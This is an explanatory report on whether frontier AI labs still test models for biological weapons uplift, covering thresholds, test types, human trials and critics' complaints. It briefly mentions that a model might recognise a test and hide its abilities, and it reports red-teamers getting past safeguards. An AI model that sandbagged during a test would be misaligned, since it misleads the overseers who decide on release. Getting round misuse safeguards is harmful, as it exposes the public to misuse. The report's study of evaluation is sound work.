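# Have frontier AI laboratories stopped testing their models for biological weapons uplift?

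## What is biological uplift, and how is a model tested for it?

Biological uplift is the help an AI model gives someone trying to make a biological weapon, beyond what that person could do without it. Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable language models, measure it because a model that helps a medical researcher plan an experiment may also help an attacker. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for singling out biology: a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and advances elsewhere in biotechnology have lowered some of the material barriers that used to protect people by default.

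From 2023 to 2025, leading AI laboratories used uplift tests as part of their main evidence when deciding whether and how to release a model. Critics now accuse the laboratories of dropping these tests or cutting back on them. The laboratories reply that they still test, but for a different purpose. In this dispute, "test" can mean anything from a quiz graded by a computer to an experiment in which people do hands-on laboratory work, and these support very different conclusions.

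### Uplift is a comparison

A model that repeats a dangerous fact from a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon, therefore define uplift as the marginal gain in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, relative to public tools alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the same idea as a subtraction. For any one route to an attack,

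expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success,

and the model's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. A model could add to the total by drawing in more attackers, by making each likelier to succeed, or by making a success worse. Most of the tests described below bear on the chance of success.

Organizations use the word "uplift" differently, which makes claims about "uplift testing" hard to compare. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it only for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another.

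Even with an agreed definition, how much uplift a model gives depends on who it helps. A novice may need knowledge that every graduate student has, while an expert gains only from saved time or a rare insight. The laboratories' safety policies therefore set more than one capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy requires stronger protections. The table follows the wording that Anterola and colleagues collected, except for CB-2, which Anthropic redefined in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). A system card is the document a laboratory publishes with a model to report its tests and the release decision.

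| Threshold | Who gets the help | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Known weapons |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Known threats |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Set reference scenarios |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist | Novel weapons |
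| OpenAI, Critical | An expert (or no one, if the model can do the whole job unaided) | Highly dangerous novel threats |

"Novice" can cover different levels of training. Amazon's biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. A finding of no uplift among them would not apply to biology graduates, whom Anthropic's CB-1 wording seems to include.

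The baseline matters just as much. OpenAI's policy compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in general use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) uses the tools of 2023. Human trials have mostly given the comparison group the current internet, much of which now has AI built in. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a small trial that compared help from Beam with help from Kimi K3, another language model. A comparison with 2021 tools counts everything AI has added since, while a comparison with a rival's model counts only the difference between the two models. Under the second approach, each release in a long series could show a negligible gain while the total help available kept growing.

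### Why the same ratio can mean different things

Laboratories often report uplift as a ratio, which is easy to misread. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines one such ratio for computer attacks as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it.

In an invented example, 0.1% of novices succeed at a hard task with the internet alone and 0.5% succeed with a model. At an easier task, the model raises success from 20% to 100%. Both gains are fivefold, but among a thousand people attempting each task, the model adds four successes at the hard task and 800 at the easier one. The four extra successes would still matter a great deal if each could start a pandemic, and the 800 would matter little if the task were a routine step that any attacker could pay someone else to do.

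Uplift is also hard to measure when success is rare. If the true success rate is one in a thousand, a comparison group of ten people will almost certainly have no successes, and the ratio can't be calculated because its denominator is zero. Trials avoid this problem by giving partial credit, for instance by scoring a written plan against a list of required steps. The resulting percentage is not the probability that the plan would work, since a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake that would make it fail.

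In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, one of the risk thresholds may have been impossible to reach. The company judged that a fivefold uplift, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would create significant additional risk, and that anything up to 2.8 times was acceptable. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that five times 25% is 125%, and that Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, no model could have reached the fivefold threshold. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two groups' scores, the assisted group would have needed 105%, which is also out of reach. Ho and Berg guess that it means the gain divided by the assisted score, which makes 0.8 equivalent to a fivefold uplift. The 2.8-fold threshold required a score of 70%,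 which was attainable.

### Five kinds of test

**Question sets** are the cheapest kind of test. The model answers a fixed list of questions and a computer usually marks them, so anyone with access to the set can repeat the test on each new model and compare the results. A well-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the questions in their own specialities. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that built the test, puts the cost of developing a question set at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, and running it costs a fraction of that. A poor score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. Although a good score shows that the model has it, the score doesn't show whether a novice could ask for that knowledge,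 understand it and act on it. Many sets are also useful only briefly, because models soon score near the top.

In **multi-step automated tasks**, the model must use software tools to complete a long assignment, again without human participants. For Claude Opus 4's long virology tasks, Anthropic said it would treat the ability as absent if the score was below 50%, take a score above 80% as positive evidence of dangerous ability, and do more testing if the score fell in between. A high score on these tasks is stronger evidence than a high score on a quiz because the model has joined the steps together itself, but it still only covers work done on a computer.

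In **expert red teaming**, specialists question a model at length and judge how much it could help an attacker. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days doing this with Claude Opus 4 and wrote a report, but the exercise had no pass mark. By September 2026, Anthropic was asking experts to rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). Experts notice things that no answer key anticipates, including errors the model states confidently, but they also disagree with each other. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two likened it to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it a 0. Without a comparison group, a high rating is only an informed opinion about uplift. Gupta and colleagues accept red teaming as proof that a dangerous ability exists, but doubt that it can show how much a whole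 population of non-experts would gain.

**Uplift trials on paper** add a comparison group. In Anthropic's version, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, the others also had Claude, and specialists graded the plans. Amazon's design is more elaborate. Some participants plan without the model on the first day and revise with it on the second, some never use it, and some have it from the start. This separates help in writing a plan from help in repairing one, and the experts who grade the plans do not know which group wrote them. If the assisted group does clearly better, the model has improved planning by non-experts, which no automated test can establish. The trial does not cover anything that happens after the planning, and Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for the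 real thing. A finding of no difference is also hard to interpret, because a group of ten is too small to reveal a moderate effect and one unusual participant can change the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes both problems in its own trial.

**Wet-lab trials** have participants do physical laboratory work using harmless stand-in materials, with and without a model's help. They come closest to measuring real-world uplift, because much laboratory skill is learned by doing and is hard to write down. SecureBio estimates that a trial large enough to give reliable results costs millions of dollars, and expects researchers to repeat one perhaps once a year, far less often than laboratories release models. Anthropic ran a smaller pilot with eight people in 2024, saw no uplift, and concluded little except that everyone did surprisingly well at fairly basic tasks.

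*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for recording success at several points along a procedure instead of a single yes or no at the end. In that study the model invented details of the laboratory's equipment and confused the volunteers, which a pass rate alone would not have shown. Ho and Berg note that a wet-lab trial can overstate uplift if the organisers supply equipment an attacker would have to find, and understate it if participants have less time and determination than an attacker would.

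### Why a low score counts for more than a high one

In most of these tests, failure is more informative than success. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* explains that a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Laboratories have used this in rule-out evaluations, where a model's failure counts as evidence that a danger is absent. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests. Suppose novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems, and answering the questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% very likely cannot give expert help, but a higher score shows only that a harder test is needed.

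The inference holds only if the test is easier than the real task and the model did its best. If either condition fails, the test can give false reassurance, which is far more dangerous in this field than a false alarm. Much of the work goes into getting the model to do its best, which researchers call elicitation. They write better prompts, supply tools, allow more time to reason, and sometimes train the model further on the subject. Released models also refuse many questions about weapons, and the score doesn't distinguish a refusal from ignorance. Laboratories therefore test a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse. Anthropic reported that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks, though it judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. Because elicitation is imperfect, SecureBio treats scores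 as lower bounds, and adds that a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do.

### Two ways to argue that a release is safe

Test results feed into a safety case, the engineering term for a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) presents the two main safety arguments about biological misuse. One is that the model cannot cause serious harm however people modify or use it. The other is that it could, but restrictions prevent that.

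The claim that the model lacks the ability is called the inability argument, and *Safety Cases* (2024) explains what a developer would have to show to support it. A red team identifies ways people could do harm with the model, then designs stand-in tasks that anyone using those methods would have to be able to do. The model must fail these tasks even after extra training on them, and must keep failing for as long as it is in use. Rule-out evaluations supply this kind of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) used an inability argument in its sketch of a safety case for the systems of that time.

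Once a model does well on the tests, the developer has to base its safety argument on safeguards instead: filters that block dangerous exchanges, checks on who holds an account, monitoring, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company took a blunt approach, launching that model with almost all biology queries blocked. A developer relying on safeguards needs evidence that they work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer that pays a red team well to get past the safeguards, gives it at least the resources a novice attacker would have, and uses the results to make a cautious estimate of the remaining risk. The developer must also show that if the safeguards suddenly failed, it could correct the problem within a month, before the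 risk crossed the threshold.

A laboratory that argues this way has less reason to establish how capable its model is at a threshold it assumes the model has crossed. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 card that it may spend less time on that question when the protections are already in place. But to estimate the remaining risk, a laboratory still needs some figure for how much an attacker who got past the protections would gain, and it still needs separate tests for a higher threshold such as CB-2. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, cannot enforce safeguards on a copy that somebody else controls, so after release their safety case rests mainly on what the model is unable to do.

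## How did these tests come to decide whether a model could be released?

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what the company would do if tests suggested that a model was dangerous. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) has since described its original promises as "conditional, or if-then, commitments", meaning that if a model has a certain ability, the company must have certain protections in place before going further.

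All of this was voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to test their models for severe risks and reduce the risks they found. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies by then, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### Why the policies began with biology

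Anthropic (2023) called bioweapons its "first area of effort" and planned to address other weapons and cyberattacks soon afterwards. The policy covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without the model. Starting an epidemic could cause harm on that scale, unlike most things a chatbot could help one person do.

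The companies also believed that many would-be attackers lacked knowledge that a language model could supply. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* argues that many biological threats are out of reach for non-experts because they do not know how to acquire or misuse them, and that a model could fill those gaps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, but singled out chemical and biological threats because their material requirements are less demanding. Nuclear weapons, for example, require fissile material, which a model can't provide.

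Private companies could also test for biological risks more easily than nuclear ones, because much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is secret. For nuclear and radiological risks, Anthropic relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which ran the tests and gave the company only high-level results. By May 2025, Anthropic was also not running its own chemical tests, because it had prioritized biology. Google DeepMind's first framework set thresholds for biology but not for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although the company was already testing for those.

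It was debatable from the start whether knowledge was the main obstacle. If the main obstacle is laboratory skill, a model that answers questions well may add little. Anthropic's 2023 policy acknowledged disagreement about which threat scenarios were right. Two years later, the company was still unsure how much hands-on skill mattered compared with theory, and some of the experts it surveyed thought others had overstated the importance of hands-on skill.

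### Test, compare, then protect or wait

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two kinds of limit that a safety policy can set. Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, while risk thresholds state an unacceptable level of risk in numbers, such as the likelihood of an outcome. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all based their first policies mainly on capability. That made the tests decisive, because a laboratory can test a model's capabilities before release, but nobody can observe the probability of an attack.

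| Policy | Original biological threshold | When to test | If a model reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 (ASL-3) | Access "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Pause training until security is ready; release only after expert red teaming finds no serious danger |
| OpenAI, 2023 (High) | Help that lets "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" create a threat, or lets an expert create a novel one | At least every twofold rise in effective compute | Release only once safeguards bring the risk down to Medium |
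| Google DeepMind, 2024 | "Significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats"; a separate level covers experts and novel threats | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of further tuning | Put release or development on hold, or run more precise tests |

Effective compute is the amount of computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better training methods. ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms, and placed its 2023 models at ASL-2. Anthropic said an ASL-2 model might offer some information about bioweapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful in practice.

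Training is continuous but tests are occasional, so a model could cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early, with a safety buffer equal to a sixfold rise in effective compute. It measured added risk against search engines and textbooks, and left other companies' language models out of the baseline so that no company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

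A company could still release a model that triggered a warning. Under Anthropic's policy, the company would pause and investigate, and if it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one and carry on. Google DeepMind gave itself a similar option. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the company's leadership decided, but the board could overrule the leadership.

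OpenAI's policy also called for two rounds of the same tests, one on the model without safeguards and one with them. The first result determined how well the company had to protect the model's weights, and the second determined whether it could release the model. So even in 2023, the company could release a model with a dangerous underlying ability if it showed that its safeguards worked.

The two earliest policies both mentioned human uplift trials. Anthropic wrote that it might need to run controlled experiments, with the safeguards switched on, before releasing an ASL-3 model. OpenAI included a trial in a sample scorecard, an invented example of how it might justify a rating. In the example, adding GPT to a search engine did not help undergraduates or biologists with doctorates write better instructions for making a biological agent, and this supported a rating of Low. OpenAI published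 a real finding of no uplift about six weeks later.

### "No significant uplift"

Two studies published in January 2024 compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. In the first, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), twelve teams of three played attackers, each planning one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot, a different one for each. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. RAND added three teams with other backgrounds, including two with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models.

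Experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, and nobody tried to carry one out. The plans written with a chatbot were on average "statistically indistinguishable" from those written without one. According to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a summary on a discussion forum, the experts did not consider any of the plans viable.

At the end of the month, OpenAI published its own, larger trial in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, by Patwardhan, Liu and colleagues. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea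 to release. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

Some of the public claims went further than the results. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that such models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by anyone other than a state. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, since the study looked only at the ability to write a plan.

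The trials were also too small to reliably detect moderate effects. A gap that is "not significant" could easily have arisen by chance, but it could also reflect a real effect. With 25 people in each group, as in OpenAI's comparisons, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. An effect that size would lift an average participant above nearly four fifths of the comparison group. If the real effect were half as large, the trial would miss it about seven times in ten. RAND compared eight plans with four, so it could have missed even larger effects. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their results depended heavily on who was in each team, and wanted future studies to be more sensitive.

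RAND's result was also limited because, when every plan fails, comparing averages reveals little about the rare attacker who might succeed. A chatbot could slightly improve a hopeless plan without affecting the risk, or it could help one unusually able team in a hundred, and a study of twelve teams would probably not include such a team.

Even a perfect trial would have assessed only the models of its time and offered no assurance about later ones. Anthropic made this point in 2025 about a 2023 experiment that had a design much like its own and found no significant difference. Models had improved substantially since then, and Anthropic's newer trials showed a clear gap. The early studies were still reasonable evidence that the chatbots of 2023 did not transform an amateur's planning.

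### The argument over o1-preview

A null result could also leave a model with the wrong risk rating, as a dispute in the autumn of 2024 showed. In September OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company found that o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack, and rated it Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. GPT-4o, whose rating OpenAI had published a month earlier, was rated Low.

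Medium covered help for experts, and High covered help that would let someone with basic training create a threat. Under the 2023 policy, OpenAI could not have released a High model without safeguards that brought the risk back down. OpenAI argued that o1-preview fell short of High because creating a threat takes hands-on laboratory skill that a model can't replace, but it had no laboratory trial to support this. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had been studying GPT-4o's help with laboratory tasks since July 2024, but OpenAI released o1-preview before any results were available. In place of a trial, it relied on three multiple-choice tests.

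Critics replied that these tests could support OpenAI's conclusion only if they were clearly easier than coaching a novice and the model clearly failed them. The final version of o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, which asks for the error in a written laboratory procedure. Human experts with internet access had scored about 79%, so the result couldn't show that the model lacked their knowledge.

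The next test covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. A near-final version of o1-preview scored 69.1%, but OpenAI published no human score for comparison, so readers could not tell whether the model had passed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) provided human scores the following year. The 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates was 63%, and a group of experts answering by consensus scored 80%. If the questions and marking had stayed the same, o1-preview had beaten most individual experts on a test that OpenAI was using as evidence of the model's limits.

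Only Cloning Scenarios, a set of 41 difficult questions about copying and joining DNA, showed a clear gap between the model and experts. The near-final model scored 39.4%, compared with about 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. The experts had specialised software that the model lacked, but when the US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview such tools, its score did not clearly improve. The questions were also meant to measure help with professional research, and an attacker might never need to solve such problems.

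A low score for a model working alone also doesn't show the limit of what a person can do with it, because a person can ask follow-up questions, break a problem into parts and check answers elsewhere. In August, OpenAI had reported that novices answering long questions about biological threats scored roughly 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. The o1-preview card later put GPT-4o's unaided score on questions of this type at about zero, though the questions or the marking may have changed in between.

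The critics complained that nobody, possibly including OpenAI, could tell from these tests whether o1-preview belonged at High, but they credited the company with publishing enough detail for outsiders to check. OpenAI later made one of the tests hard enough for models to fail again by turning 108 of the ProtocolQA questions into open-ended ones. Nineteen scientists with doctorates answered them, with a median score of 42%, and every OpenAI model in the comparison, including ChatGPT agent in July 2025, scored lower.

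In September 2024, OpenAI rated o1-preview as Medium risk because it had no proof that the model could help a novice. Less than a year later, Anthropic and OpenAI treated the same kind of uncertainty as a reason for stronger protections.

### Why Claude Opus 4 got stronger protections and Sonnet 4 did not

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, it judged that the model did not need ASL-3 protections but acknowledged that models in the near future might. It therefore began preparing the protections, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. In May it released Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. By then it had narrowed the ASL-3 threshold for these weapons to the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, which it now calls CB-1.

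The most direct evidence came from the two-day planning trial, which had eight to ten people in each group. The contracting firms Sepal AI and Mercor supplied the participants. The assisted groups used versions of Claude with the safeguards removed, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
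| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The earlier Sonnet 3.7 had reached a ratio of 1.53 under the same rubric. Every participant in the new trial, with or without Claude, produced a plan with critical failures.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's 2.8-fold line for acceptable risk, but Anthropic decided that the result was "sufficiently close" to the line that it could not rule ASL-3 out. That was sensible, given how small the groups were. Opus 4's group would have crossed the line if its average had been seven points higher, at 70%. If the true averages were at the far ends of the published margins, the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Such extremes are unlikely, but the trial was too imprecise to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8.

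The other tests did not settle the question. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on the two long virology tasks, so only one result passed the 80% mark for positive evidence of danger. Deloitte's red team reported substantially higher risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far below Anthropic's limit of 27, but Anthropic gave that result little weight because the human grading was unreliable. The Virology Capabilities Test did not help either, because Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the expert average.

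Sonnet 4 looked safer, but the tests did not clear it outright. It scored 55% and 63.5% on virology, within the 50% to 80% range where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. The margin of error on its trial result included ratios above 2.8, and the participants had used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable. Anthropic relied on the overall pattern. Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7, which was already on the market under ASL-2, and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. Anthropic was judging that Sonnet 4 was not much more dangerous than Sonnet 3.7, so the decision depended on its having been right about Sonnet 3.7.

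The burden of proof in Anthropic's policy decided the matter for Opus 4. Anthropic explains in *Activating ASL3 protections* that a model needs the stronger ASL-3 protections if it reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic said it had not established whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if later testing showed that it did not. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, was similarly tentative, telling *TIME* that Anthropic's modelling suggested that misuse by a novice "might be possible" (quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical forum post).

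In May 2025, inconclusive tests were enough to change the terms on which Anthropic released Opus 4. The company could be cautious because the protections were ready. They included filters that check questions and answers, a reward scheme for people who find ways around the filters, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights. Without them, Anthropic would have had to choose under the if-then rule between delaying Opus 4 and arguing that the model was safe enough as it was. Ho and Berg questioned whether the published tests supported the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since been rebuilt around regular risk reports.

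### OpenAI's warning and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI reached a similar position within weeks. On 18 June 2025, it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level, which its reasoning model o3 had not yet reached. OpenAI admitted that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. It was unwilling to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

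OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had also changed by this time. The 2023 version allowed a release only if safeguards brought a model's risk down to Medium. The 2025 version allowed the release of a model rated High once the company had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The decision now depended less on a score and more on an argument about the safeguards.

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that its previous models were already on the cusp of High, and that enough recent improvements, each apparently minor, could together bring a model to that level. Comparing each model only with the one before would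 miss this kind of gradual increase.

The test results fitted that description. With its refusal training removed, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, though all of them beat the average human score. SecureBio found that it did about as well as o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. It got four of ten very hard questions of that kind right, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with the model and saw substantial potential for uplift, mostly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought that someone with less training would still need practical skill and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

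Because the model was officially rated High, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were good enough. It ran automated monitors on all the agent's traffic and hired 16 people with relevant doctorates to try to get past the protections. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk limits. OpenAI fixed some of these and decided that the content in the others was allowed. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across a wide range of questions on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched those too.

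The same set of safeguard tests included a controlled experiment with novices. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers from the same month, evidently did not count this experiment, since it lists one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six developers, including OpenAI. In the experiment's main round, OpenAI recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. After practicing with ChatGPT agent for at least a day, each took two one-hour quizzes about making biological threats, one with ordinary internet resources and the other with the agent as well.

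| | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| First topic | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Second topic | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and tested whether the gain was bigger than that. The p-values were 0.95 and 0.99. Values this close to 1 are evidence against a large effect, whereas an ordinary non-significant result would have shown little. A moderate effect is still possible. On the first topic, people using the agent scored 5.8 points higher, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the true difference could be twice that. If everyone took the unaided quiz first, as OpenAI's description suggests, practice or tiredness could also have affected the scores.

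More importantly, the participants used the product with its safeguards on, whereas participants in Anthropic's experiment had used Claude with the safeguards removed. Refusals and filters could have lowered the scores, so the experiment could not show whether the underlying model belonged at High, and OpenAI did not use it for that. Instead, OpenAI cited the result as evidence that users were unlikely to get dangerous help by asking a series of innocent-looking questions, because novices had been "unable to gain significant uplift". But the participants had an hour, and according to OpenAI's own threat analysis, a real attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months.

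## What exactly is said to have been dropped or weakened?

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model with safeguards meant for dangerous models, although neither had shown that its model was dangerous. Critics have since accused laboratories of giving up on testing. That accusation combines at least five claims, and different evidence would settle each.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
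|---|---|---|
| Laboratories run fewer costly human trials | Fewer trials per major release than in 2024 and 2025 | As many trials as before, or larger ones that cover several releases |
| They no longer try to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold | Release after release that assumes the answer, with no test that could change it | New tests that could still place a model below the threshold |
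| Results no longer affect releases | Alarming results followed by an unchanged release | A delay, a restriction or a stronger protection that followed from a result |
| Outsiders can't judge the tests | Reports without pass marks, human scores or reasons | A report that lets a reader get from the scores to the conclusion |
| Some developers never tested seriously | No account of biological testing at the time of release | A dated account with methods and results |

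### Scores without explanations

In June 2025, the main complaint was about the companies' reasoning. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that companies published high scores and declared their models safe, but rarely explained how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI, for example, reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model came close to saturating the first and matched or beat experts on the rest, yet OpenAI judged it to be below its High capability threshold. Stein-Perlman thought the results suggested that o3 was dangerous, and wrote that they "certainly don't seem to rule it out". He also complained that OpenAI had not said what result would change its mind.

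Google DeepMind published even less about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It said the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the most difficult stages of making a weapon, and gave results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores. Readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or would be safe even if it were stronger.

Anthropic set thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. It also changed its position on one set of biology questions without acknowledging the change. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said the set was saturated and could no longer be used to rule out danger, but it later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on the same set.

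Stein-Perlman also suspected that poor elicitation was making models look weaker than they were. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with more effort, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. When Google DeepMind recalculated a model's score on a test of AI research to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman described these examples as cherry-picked, and neither involves biology, so they show how large such an error can be but not how large it was in the biological tests.

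One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that high pass marks might be sensible, because a model can do well on short tests and still be little use for work that requires a long memory and learning on the job. But the reader could not see why, by that reasoning, Opus 4 would be dangerous and Sonnet 4 safe.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a narrower criticism at about the same time. He thought that only one published test, the two-day planning trial Anthropic had used to clear Sonnet 4, came close to ruling out danger. But Anthropic had published so little about the trial that outsiders did not know why it had chosen its uplift threshold, why a low score would rule out the most worrying kinds of attack, or whether it had trained the participants well enough to get the most from Claude. No one had run the trial on o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could not clear those models.

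Greenblatt estimated perhaps a 35% chance that o3 was above the relevant threshold if testers drew out its full ability, but acknowledged limited expertise in some of the subjects involved. Greenblatt considered Anthropic's biological testing the best in the industry, but said the public record was also consistent with a company choosing thresholds to get the answer it wanted.

A full account of a weapons test could help an attacker, so companies have a reason to withhold details. Greenblatt proposed that they hire outside experts with no stake in the result, show them everything, and let them publish their conclusions and how sure they were. The companies could also have stated their own uncertainty as a number, which would have revealed nothing sensitive.

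A checklist makes the complaint easier to test where companies can publish the details safely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored three company reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed. This kind of scoring can establish whether a company gave a human baseline or described its elicitation, but not whether a pass mark was sensible, which was the main point in dispute over Sonnet 4.

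### Treating the threshold as crossed

The companies' argument changed within three months. Stein-Perlman (2025) pointed out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by late August, four developers were saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4. The companies therefore had to show that they could prevent misuse of the models and theft of their weights.

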